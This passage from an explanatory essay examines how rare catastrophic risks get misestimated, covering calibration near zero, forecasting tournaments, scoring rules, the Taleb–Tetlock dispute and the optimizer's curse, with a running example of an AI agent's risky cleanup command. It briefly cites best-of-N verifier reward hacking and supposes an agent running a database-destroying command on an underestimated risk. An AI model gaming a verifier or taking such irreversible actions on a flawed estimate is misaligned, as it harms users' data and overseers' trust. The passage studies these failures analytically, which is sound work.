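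The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. When Jones and colleagues instead fitted a lognormal curve to all the queries in the test, the forecasts were too low 72% of the time. A curve that fits typical queries well can be badly wrong about the most dangerous ones. This is a reason to distrust the lognormal belief used earlier to illustrate the mean. But a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not check it on deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test. A developer who expects a billion queries would have to extend it much further.

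### When the assumed inputs are wrong

All these methods take the distribution of inputs as given. Suppose the tester of the cleanup command believes that one machine in a million has the hidden link, when the true figure is one in 10,000. The test, with links on half of the machines, still destroys about 500 databases. But each loss now gets a weight of 1 in 500,000, so the estimate is 1 in 10 million, with a standard error of 4%. The tester has repeated the agent's mistake. The estimate is 100 times too low, and more trials would reduce only the standard error.

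With language models, the assumed distribution is often further from reality. Users don't send models random strings of tokens, and Parulekar and Liu say their results do not show how the methods would perform on natural prompts or large models. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source. They suggest using records of past queries, but point out that attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

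The Alignment Research Center considers making the distribution broad enough to include almost any input. Such a distribution would contain dangerous inputs, but most of its inputs would be unrealistic. It might also miss the input that matters, because a model that meant to cause harm could wait for something that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later.

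An output that a test counts as dangerous may also cause no harm. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as useful instructions for making a dangerous substance if it contained a specific keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. A warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners would presumably have counted too. In the cleanup command example, a tester might establish that a model writes a destructive command in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, but whether the database is lost still depends on the permission filter and the backup.

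## Checking whether estimates near zero are calibrated

Many estimates of rare harm come from the judgement of a person or an AI agent rather than from a simulation, so a reviewer has to ask how accurate the estimator's earlier estimates were. An estimator is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A weather forecaster can build up a record to check this in a few years, but almost nobody can do so for estimates like 1 in 10 million.

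### How many resolved cases a check needs

Forty resolved cases are usually enough to tell whether events happen 10% or 30% of the time. If the tester decides on 30% whenever eight or more of the forty events occur, the tester will be wrong about one time in twenty, whichever rate is true. Telling 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100,000 equally well takes about 300,000 cases, by the rule of three. Even if the true rate is 1 in 10 million, a disaster has a 3% chance of occurring among those cases and misleading the tester. An agent that made a hundred such estimates a day would need more than eight years to accumulate that many cases.

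The cases must also be comparable. Suppose 99% of the actions that an agent rates at 1 in 10 million carry that risk, and the other 1% carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average risk across the group is then about 1 in 100,000. A tester who counted disasters would learn that the agent's estimates are a hundred times too low on average, but not which actions carry the higher risk. Until someone can tell them apart, 1 in 100,000 is the right estimate for each action.

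Good calibration in the middle of the probability scale doesn't show that estimates near zero are calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that forecast series such as heart rates and shop reviews. For each forecast, a model gives nine levels, from the one that 10% of outcomes should fall below to the one that 90% should fall below. The main measure of calibration is the average gap between those percentages and the shares of outcomes that actually fell below each level. The paper loosely treats a gap under 5 percentage points as good, and it examines tail probabilities separately in an appendix.

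Suppose such a model predicts a bell curve, but the outcomes follow a curve with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same 10th and 90th percentiles). The predicted and true probabilities differ by only 1.3 percentage points on average. But the model gives a 1 in 3.5 million chance of an outcome more than five of its standard deviations above the middle, and the true chance is about 1 in 260.

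### Overconfidence and compression

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Knowing with Certainty*, asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on being right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right about 73% of the time. At odds of a million to one, they were wrong about one time in ten, so they understated their chance of error by a factor of 100,000. Most were willing to bet money on their answers.

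Other evidence points the opposite way. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people to judge how often various causes kill. The participants overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, a pattern called compression because the answers crowd towards the middle. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it.

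Compression doesn't guarantee that low estimates are safe, even though an agent that overestimates a small risk can lose no more than the benefit of acting. Fischhoff and colleagues sorted the answers by the odds people had stated, while Lichtenstein and colleagues compared judgements with the true frequencies, and random error alone can produce the patterns that both found. Suppose half of all events have a chance of 1 in 1,000, half have a chance of 1 in 100,000, and an estimator confuses the two kinds 10% of the time. For events with a true chance of 1 in 100,000, the average estimate is about 11 in 100,000, which is too high by a factor of eleven. For events that the estimator *rates* at 1 in 100,000, the average true chance is also about 11 in 100,000, so those ratings are too low by the same factor.

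An agent deciding whether to act knows only its own estimate of the risk. It may well overestimate risks that are actually small in general and still underestimate the ones it rates as small.

A commenter on Morris's post thought that errors towards zero would rarely matter, because people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, and because a few answers that are far too low cannot move a group's median. That may be true of a panel that reports its median, but a single agent acting on its own estimate has no group median to filter out its errors.

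### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can affect an estimate more than anything the estimator knows. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions, estimated the risk of global catastrophes. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

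In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the original medians. By comparison, a tenfold error in the agent's estimate changes the choice in the running example.

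The survey changed both the answer format and the examples, so it cannot show which one moved the answers. One commenter on the announcement proposed separating them by showing some respondents the rare examples as percentages and having others answer in odds after everyday examples, such as rolling a five (1 in 6). An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. Another commenter replied that even if odds lowered the experts' estimates by only four orders of magnitude, the difference would be enormous.

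The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 100 billion times the lowest. Extreme answers inflate this range, but *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out the answers of zero and still finds a wide spread. The geometric mean for AI extinction is about 1 in 18,000 per year, and one forecaster in twenty gave less than about 1 in 80 million.

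Later results don't settle who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Thirty-eight questions are enough to show that someone's 20% estimates should have been 60%, but too few to test an estimate of 1 in 100,000. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events. They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only on long-range questions, which won't resolve soon.

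### What scoring rules do near zero

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened, and it is *proper* if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Under the log score, a forecaster who states $p$ pays $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. If the true probability is $q$, stating $p$ instead costs, on average, an extra

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

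When the true probability is 1 in 100,000, stating 1 in 10 million adds 0.000036 to the expected log loss, while stating 1 in 1,000 adds 0.00094. Both estimates are off by a factor of 100, but the overestimate adds 26 times as much. Under squared error, also called the Brier score, stating $q$ when the true probability is $p$ adds $(p-q)^2$, so the overestimate adds 10,000 times as much as the underestimate. Stating 61% when the true probability is 60% adds about a million times as much as the underestimate does.

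For the decision, the opposite error is worse. In the running example, an agent that states a probability of 1 in 1,000 correctly refrains, while one that states 1 in 10 million acts and loses 9 on average each time.

Over a short record, an underestimate usually scores better than the true probability. When no disaster happens, the lower forecast scores better under any proper scoring rule that distinguishes the two. After 10,000 cases without a disaster, a forecaster who always says 1 in 10 million is ahead of one who correctly says 1 in 100,000 by about 0.1 under the log score. The first disaster would lower the underestimating forecaster's score by 4.6 more than the other's, but there is a 90% chance that none occurs in 10,000 cases.

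The *Itakura–Saito loss*, which Wu and Hilton used to grade their estimates of rare outputs, reverses the asymmetry:

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1.$$

With this loss, the underestimate scores 94 and the overestimate 3.6. The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a given relative error produces the same loss however rare the event is. Under the log score, a hundredfold underestimate of a 1 in 100 event produces a thousand times as much loss as the same error about a 1 in 100,000 event, so the common events dominate the total.

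Parulekar and Liu place these rules in one family. The loss adds up the distance from the truth at every probability $t$ between truth and estimate, and gives each level a weight:

$$\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on levels near zero, which lie between the true probability and an underestimate. The table gives the results for $\varepsilon = 0$ and a true probability of 1 in 100,000.

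| $\alpha$ | Loss | Cost of stating 1 in 10 million, relative to stating 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error | 1/10,000 |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 1/26 |
| 1.5 | No common name | Equal |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 26 |

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of exactly zero. The shift $\varepsilon$ makes it finite, so a tester can compare a method that sometimes returns zero with one that never does. Parulekar and Liu's rule of thumb is to divide a hundredth of the smallest true probability by the largest relative error, which here gives a shift of 1 in a billion. With $\alpha = 2$, the loss is then about 10,000 for an estimate of zero, compared with 93 for an estimate of 1 in 10 million.

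All of these losses are proper, so an agent that gives equal credence to 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 should still report the mean, about 5 in a million, without adding a safety margin, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The asymmetry matters when a tester chooses between imperfect estimators, one of which errs low and another high. Squared error on the *logarithms* treats both errors alike, but it is not proper, because the same agent would do best by reporting the geometric mean, 1 in a million.

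The formulas also contain $q$, the true probability, which a tester knows only in special cases, such as small models that can be run billions of times. For most real events, the tester has only the record of what happened, and that record contains the same number of disasters whichever scoring rule is used.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that some people forecast political and economic events consistently well. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, doubts that this skill helps with catastrophes. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticised single-number forecasts of quantities such as pandemic deaths, where a few extreme cases can make up most of the total. They called Tetlock's superforecasting programme a "masquerade" and wanted risk managers to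 use instead extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the programme had never focused on tail risks. It grew out of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, with questions about events that the organisers judged 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 of these questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods probably falls towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody has tested superforecaster teams on tail risks.

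Their own illustration suggests that the skill would not be enough even if it carried over in full. In it, superforecasters raise the alarm for half of the real threats and 16% of the false ones. An alarm therefore roughly triples the probability that a threat is real, for example from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000. But telling 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100,000 takes evidence that shifts the probability by a factor of a hundred.

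For tail risks, Tetlock and colleagues suggest other methods, including the log score, which they call "extremely punitive toward missing tiny-probability events". If such an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 1 in 10 million receives a log penalty of 16, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1. But if the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the event is so rare that this forecast's average log penalty is only 0.000036 higher than that of an accurate forecast.

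Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with an argument about the size of the harm. Let $P_K$ be the probability that the harm exceeds a threshold $K$, and $G_K$ the expected harm from all outcomes above it. Then

$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx.$$

The first term is the probability multiplied by the harm at the threshold. The integral adds the expected harm beyond the threshold, and a forecaster who estimates $P_K$ well may know nothing about that extra harm. Fat-tailed harms often follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. A lower tail index $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the total is then $K P_K$ multiplied by $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

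In the running example, the penalty is exactly 1,000,000, so the second term disappears and the objection does not apply. But suppose 1,000,000 is only the smallest harm that counts as a disaster. With a tail index of 1.5, the expected penalty triples and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 3 million. With an index of 1.1, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 11 million, and the agent should refrain even if its estimate of 1 in 10 million is exactly right.

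Taleb and colleagues put the index for pandemics well below 1, where the formula gives an infinite expected harm. The true expected harm is finite because a pandemic cannot kill more people than exist, but most of it comes from the largest pandemics, which nobody has observed. Cirillo, who co-wrote the paper that opened the dispute, warns in *Forecasting* (2020) that a million observations of a fat-tailed quantity can be as uninformative as one. He recommends treating anything with an index up to 2.5 as practically unpredictable.

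Still, better estimates of $P_K$ can have practical benefits, although Taleb and colleagues see none. If the shape of the tail stays the same, the expected harm is proportional to $P_K$, so a hundredfold error in the probability causes a hundredfold error in the expected harm. In Taleb and colleagues' example, refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would probably make no difference. But Tetlock and colleagues describe a president who raises an estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% after an intelligence briefing, which could justify a great deal of preparation.

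Tetlock and colleagues also point out that a precautionary rule needs some way to dismiss far-fetched dangers. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues had acknowledged that frivolous risk claims exist and had limited their precautions to systemic risks from fat-tailed, multiplicative processes. Someone still has to judge whether a proposed mechanism is plausible enough to count, and Tetlock and colleagues seem right that this is a probability judgement, even if nobody writes down a number.

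The two sides disagree about a paper that Taleb and Tetlock wrote together in 2013. Tetlock reads it as calling the two approaches complementary, and Taleb reads it as saying the opposite. Tetlock and colleagues have also demanded to see the returns from Taleb's bets on market crashes, while Taleb and colleagues ask why the superforecasters aren't rich. Neither the returns nor the forecasters' wealth would show whether anyone can tell a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

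*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can score against outcomes. Skilled forecasters earn points by predicting one another's judgements. In the XPT, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But an error that everyone shares would not lower anyone's score. If a question's wording lowered everyone's answers by a factor of a thousand, a forecaster would score best by predicting those lowered answers.

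### A procedure for checking an estimator

A tester can avoid most of the waiting by using *reference events*, whose frequency is already known. For the cleanup command, the tester could describe several fleets of machines to the agent, with the kind of evidence it would normally have. The command would destroy the database 1 time in 1,000 in one fleet and 1 time in 10 million in another. The tester then compares each of the agent's estimates with the known frequency. Morris describes a similar plan for human forecasters, who would make judgements about simulated worlds. If the agent's errors have a spread of one power of ten, the tester can use thirty reference events to measure its average bias to within a factor of about 1.5, which is precise enough to expose a hundredfold underestimate.

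Events with well-known probabilities, such as being struck by lightning, make poor reference events because the estimator may remember the figure. The events should also resemble the real task. An agent could estimate risk well on fleets where the evidence mentions every danger, but badly on a machine where someone has mislabelled the live database.

The tester then groups the results by the agent's stated probability and averages the *true* probabilities in each group. If the events that the agent rates near 1 in 10 million have an average true probability above 1 in a million, the agent should not act on such a rating. This average depends on how many dangerous fleets the tester included, so the mix of fleets needs to match what the agent meets in its work, which the tester may know only roughly.

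The next check is to ask for the same probability as a percentage, as 1 in X, and as the expected number of disasters in 10 million runs. The commenter on Morris's post suggested another format, in which the respondent picks an order of magnitude and then narrows it down. With an AI agent, the tester can put each version in a fresh session, where the agent can't see its earlier answers. If the question includes examples, the tester should vary them independently of the format, which the XPT survey did not do. If the answers are 1 in 10 million in one format and 1 in 100,000 in another, the estimate is too unstable to justify acting, since the average of the two is about five times the break-even probability.

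Morris also mentions comparing a risk with an anchor, such as the risk of being struck by lightning. For a decision, the most useful anchor is an event with the break-even probability. If that probability is one in a million, the agent could say whether losing the database is more or less likely than drawing the one marked ticket out of a million.

Estimates for nested events can be checked against each other without knowing how often the events occur. The chance of losing the database can't exceed the chance of losing any file at all, and the chance of a loss this week can't exceed the chance of one this month. The sizes of the estimates must also be consistent. If the agent gives 1 in 10 million for a loss in a single run and 1 in 1,000 for at least one loss in 1,000 independent runs, the second estimate implies about 1 in a million per run, ten times the first.

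Nested questions can also show whether people are answering the question they were asked. The XPT counted a fall in the population to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%, as extinction. Another commenter on Morris's post suspected that many forecasters had losses of 99% to 99.99% in mind, and suggested asking about the levels in between. A forecaster who gives almost the same probability at every level has probably not thought about how the levels differ.

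Consistent answers can still be wrong. An estimator that divided every small probability by 100 would pass all the nested checks, because its answers would still rank correctly and add up. It would also give the same answer in every format. The tester would need the reference events to detect the error.

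## Correcting for having picked the option that looked safest

An estimator can pass all of these checks and still mislead an agent that compares plans. Suppose the agent thinks of ten ways to free up disk space, estimates the risk of each, and carries out the one with the lowest estimate. That plan may be safer than the others, or the agent may have underestimated its risk the most. Usually both are partly true, so the lowest estimate tends to be too low even if the agent's estimates were unbiased before it chose.

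### Three options worth nothing

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) illustrate the problem using three options that each have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. With 10 options, the highest estimate averages 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average of about 2 for 30 options.

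The general proof takes one line. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate $V_k$ and $m$ the option with the highest true value $\mu_m$. Then $V_k \ge V_m$ and $\mu_k \le \mu_m$, so

$$V_k - \mu_k \ge V_m - \mu_m.$$

The right-hand side averages zero because $m$ does not depend on the estimates. The left-hand side, the analyst's disappointment, averages more than zero unless the analyst always picks the best option.

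The average disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this after a consultant found an error in their simulation. The curse also weakens when the estimates share an error. An analyst who overestimates the oil in a field will overestimate the value of every plan for developing it, and choosing among the plans adds little to that mistake.

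*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows that when an analyst picks the option with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate is biased low. The same bias affects an agent looking for the safest plan.

### Searching for the safest plan

Suppose every plan truly carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of the catastrophic penalty, and the agent's estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. Measured in powers of ten, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so Smith and Winkler's numbers apply directly. The lowest of 10 estimates is on average 1.54 powers of ten below the true risk.

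| Plans compared | Typical lowest estimate | Value of acting, as the agent sees it | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | −9 | −9 |
| 10 | 3 in 10 million | +0.7 | −9 |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | +0.9 | −9 |
| 100 | 3 in 100 million | +0.97 | −9 |

The agent in the running example could therefore have reached its estimate of 1 in 10 million by comparing about 30 plans with no more than its usual inaccuracy. If half the variance in its errors were shared by all the plans, the lowest of 10 estimates would still be about 8 in 10 million, which is below break-even.

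An agent that considers one plan at a time has the same problem if it acts whenever the estimate is below break-even. About 16% of these plans would pass, and their estimates would average about 3 in 10 million, similar to the lowest of 10 estimates. This also happens to companies that launch only the product changes that did well in a trial. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this selection inflates the measured benefits of such changes at Meta.

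Planning software can make the bias worse by searching more thoroughly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, warns that the search amplifies the model's errors because it selects the actions with the most favourable predicted outcomes. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this in robot control. A verifier scored several candidate actions, and as the number of candidates grew, the selection increasingly favoured those with overoptimistic scores. Picking at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, worked modestly better than always taking the top one.

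Comparing plans is still useful when some really are safer than others. If the true risks have a spread of half a power of ten around 1 in 100,000, the plan with the lowest of 10 estimates typically has a true risk of about 4.5 in a million. Choosing that plan roughly halves the risk, but an agent relying on its estimates would conclude that the risk had fallen by a factor of 50.

How much a larger search helps depends on how often the estimator makes enormous errors. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows for a simplified case that a larger search can keep improving the choice, stop improving it, or end up no better than a random pick, depending on the tail of the errors. Suppose a bug makes the agent's script return zero for one plan in 100. Among 100 plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a zero, and the agent will then choose that plan whether or not it is safe.

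### Shrinking the estimate

Using the mean of the agent's belief is not always enough to correct for this. With errors of this size, it multiplies each estimate by about 14. The lowest of 10 estimates rises to about 4 in a million, which is high enough for the agent to reject that option. But the lowest of 100 rises only to 0.4 in a million, and the agent goes ahead.

The agent also has to consider what plans of this kind are usually like. Smith and Winkler recommend treating the result of an analysis as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior. When both follow bell curves, the combined estimate is

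$$\text{prior centre} + b \times (\text{estimate} - \text{prior centre}), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of the true values and $\sigma$ is the spread of the errors. The formula is called *shrinkage* because it moves the estimate towards the prior centre, keeping only the fraction $b$ of the distance between them. The noisier the estimate, the more of that distance it loses, from almost none for a precise estimate to almost all for a very noisy one.

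For the lowest of 10 plans, the calculation in powers of ten goes as follows.

1. The prior is centred on 1 in 100,000, or −5, with a spread of 0.5. The estimate is 3 in 10 million, or about −6.5, with an error spread of 1.
2. The fraction to keep is $b = 0.5^2/(0.5^2 + 1^2) = 0.2$.
3. The estimate is 1.5 below the centre, so the corrected figure is $-5 - 0.2 \times 1.5 = -5.3$, or about 5 in a million.

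That is five times the break-even probability, so the agent refuses. The mean of the corrected belief is about 8 in a million, which makes acting worth about −7. Under this prior, most of the 1.5 powers of ten has to be error, because the agent's errors are typically twice as large as the differences between plans. The agent should act only if the raw estimate is below about 1 in 140 billion.

The formula doesn't use the number of plans. If the prior is right, a plan's estimate means the same thing whether the agent considered one plan or a thousand. A longer search only produces a more extreme estimate, which the formula shrinks by a larger amount. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that an agent that chooses by its corrected estimates will on average be neither disappointed nor pleasantly surprised, provided its prior matches the distribution that the true values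 come from.

### Where the prior comes from

In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) sums up the difficulty with Bayesian correction by asking, "where do you get these pdf's [probability distributions]?" The table shows how different priors change the same estimate of 3 in 10 million.

| Prior centre | Spread of true risks | Mean after shrinkage | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
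| 1 in 100,000 | Half a power of ten | 8.4 in a million | −7.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | One power of ten | 6.5 in a million | −5.5 |
| 1 in a million | Half a power of ten | 1.3 in a million | −0.3 |
| 1 in 10 million | Half a power of ten | 0.2 in a million | +0.8 |

An agent that believes plans like this typically carry a 1 in 10 million risk of catastrophe will act, and the correction will make it more confident. It has made the running example's mistake in its prior rather than its estimate. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper from Meta, note that selection arguably makes Bayesian methods even more sensitive to the prior. Their remedy adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, and in the later version it reduced bias even when the assumptions were badly wrong. But Meta can check its methods against the measured results of real experiments, while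 an agent has no comparable record of catastrophes to check its correction against.

One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the candidates. *SAGE* (2026), a method that has an AI agent search for better prompts, does this for the gains it measures. For the ten plans, the prior centre would be the average of all ten estimates, and $\tau^2$ would be their variance minus the variance due to error. If the plans are all equally dangerous, error accounts for nearly all of the variance, $b$ is close to zero, and every estimate moves almost all the way to the average. That average would typically be within a factor of two of the true 1 in 100,000.

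This correction requires the estimates for the rejected plans and the size of the agent's usual errors, which a tester can measure with reference events. It can't remove an error that all the estimates share, such as an overlooked link to the live database, because their average contains the same error.

### Safety margins and second estimates

An agent without a usable prior could leave a margin for error instead. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) examines this for strategies whose cost must stay under a limit. Its rule accepts a strategy only if the estimated cost plus a multiple of the estimate's uncertainty is within the limit.

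The safety margin has to grow with the number of plans the agent compares. Suppose the agent accepts a plan only if its estimated risk is at least 44 times below break-even, the usual 95% margin for a single estimate with errors of this size. A plan with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 passes only 0.4% of the time. But if the agent compares 100 such plans, the safest-looking one has a 34% chance of passing.

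A second, independent estimate avoids both problems. The agent picks a plan using the first estimate and decides whether to carry it out using only the second. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the second estimate has no selection bias, because its errors did not influence the choice. Double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, uses the same idea. Ordinary Q-learning values a situation by its highest-rated next action, which makes the value too high. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of ratings, using one to choose the action and the other to value it.

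In the example, a fresh estimate of the chosen plan would be above break-even 84% of the time, so the agent would usually refuse. But if it checks the next plan on its list after each refusal, it starts selecting on the second estimate too. After four plans, the chance that at least one has passed is about 50%.

### When the correction changes the ranking

If all the estimates are equally noisy and the plans share one prior, shrinkage moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the prior's centre. The order of the estimates doesn't change, so the plan that looked safest is still the best choice if the agent has to pick one. The correction affects only whether that plan is worth carrying out. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the related point that the best correction for experiments depends on what the decision-maker wants from it.

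The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose plan A is an unusual command with an estimated risk of 3 in 100 million and errors of a factor of ten. Plan B is a routine command with an estimated risk of 3 in 10 million and errors of a factor of two. With the same prior as before, the mean risk rises to about 5 in a million for A but only 0.9 in a million for B. B is therefore barely worth carrying out and A is not, even though A's estimated risk was ten times lower.

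An agent that ranks plans by their raw estimates will therefore favour the ones it understands least. Using different priors for different plans can also change the ranking. If unusual commands have typically been more dangerous than routine ones, plan A's estimate needs a prior centred on a higher probability of catastrophe, as well as more shrinkage.

### Ranking the most dangerous threats

Someone who searches for the *largest* risk gets the opposite bias. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, by the blogger titotal (2026), models this for rankings of threats to humanity, such as the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

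In the model's default version, a researcher examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities of causing extinction start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law in which a threat is a tenth as likely to exceed a threshold ten times higher. The researcher's errors have a spread of two powers of ten, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The model caps estimates at 100%. Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of 60,000. In one run, the researcher estimated the top threat's probability at 6.64% when it was actually 0.00002%.

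The overestimate depends heavily on the settings. It was a factor of about 1,000 with 10 threats and about a million with 1,000 threats. Each additional power of ten in the errors multiplied it by roughly 100. titotal could make the overestimate disappear by combining favourable settings, including a strong tendency to underestimate every threat, while the opposite combination gave a factor of a trillion.

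The spread of the errors can be estimated from disagreement among forecasters. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Disagreement is only a rough guide to error. It misses mistakes that everyone shares, and it can overstate the error in a group's median, which can be much more accurate than the individual estimates.

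The commenter dan.pandori objected that the true risks in the model were too similar and the errors too large, and that these two choices fully explained the result. titotal then reran the model with a power law, which allowed larger differences between threats, and with errors of 1.5 powers of ten. The median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. This supports the direction of the bias, but two moderate changes had shrunk the factor several hundredfold.

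Another commenter, Jack_S, pointed out that the model's assumptions exclude threats with a high true probability. Under the default power law, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 0.1%, so the assumptions alone make a researcher who reports a 5% threat almost certainly wrong. Whether such threats exist in reality is the question in dispute.

Jack_S also doubted that concern about AI came from a ranking, since several people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone put a number on it. The curse applies only to the extent that people picked a threat for its high estimate. According to titotal, the curse can still have an indirect effect, because people are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes partly because of earlier rankings, and they may have adopted the errors behind those rankings. Neither writer measured how much of the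 attention to AI came from rankings.

Coming top of a noisy ranking is evidence that an option's estimate is too high, which can justify lowering it by several orders of magnitude without learning anything new about the threat. The post compares this to an auction, where a sensible bidder offers less than their own valuation because winning would mean that everyone else valued the item less. Jim Buhler asked what the estimate should move towards, since a prior for health charities is little help in judging efforts to prevent extinction. This is also Ben-Haim's question, and the post has no data to answer it.

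In a variant of the model, half of the threats are "grounded", with errors of one power of ten, and half are "speculative", with errors of two powers of ten. The true probabilities follow the same power law in both halves. In the median case, the top speculative threat appears 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one is actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. A funder could therefore do better by choosing from the grounded half, as the commenter MaxReith observed. When all the errors have the same spread, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

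The post has not been peer-reviewed, and titotal claims no expertise in the subject. Nobody can check the model against true probabilities of extinction, and titotal considers the power law its most likely weak point. The model also leaves out errors that several estimates share, and including them would probably reduce the bias. The headline factor of 60,000 is a median, but a decision about how much to spend on a threat depends on the mean, which a few truly dangerous threats would raise. Nobody should divide an estimate by 60,000, and titotal does not suggest ignoring the threats.

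A safety factor applied to every estimate can't correct both for picking the highest estimate and for picking the lowest. Suppose a security team uses the running example's estimator to find the worst of 100 hazards, each with a true probability of 1 in 100,000. The top hazard will typically get an estimate of about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times too high. An agent that uses the same estimator to find the safest of 100 equally dangerous plans will typically get about 3 in 100 million, which is 300 times too low. Multiplying every estimate by 300 would correct the agent's figure but raise the team's to nearly 100%.

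A plan chosen for reasons unrelated to its risk needs neither adjustment, but the agent may not know how a plan was chosen, as when a user asks for a particular command because nine others looked too dangerous. A reviewer who receives only the chosen plan and its estimate can't tell whether it was picked for looking safe, so the agent should log every plan it considered, with the estimates and the reason for the choice.

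## Measuring how AI agents treat rare outcomes

A log of rejected plans contains the probabilities an agent wrote down. But the agent may act as if they were different, and any danger it overlooked won't appear in the log. A test of how an agent handles rare harms can therefore measure the probability the agent states, the probability its choices imply, and whether it considers the harm at all.

Suppose an agent runs the cleanup command although the true probability of losing the database is 1 in 100,000. It may have estimated 1 in 10 million, in which case it needs better estimates. It may have correctly estimated 1 in 100,000 and run the command anyway. Or it may never have checked whether a folder links to the live database, so it had no estimate to correct.

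### Reading a probability off a choice

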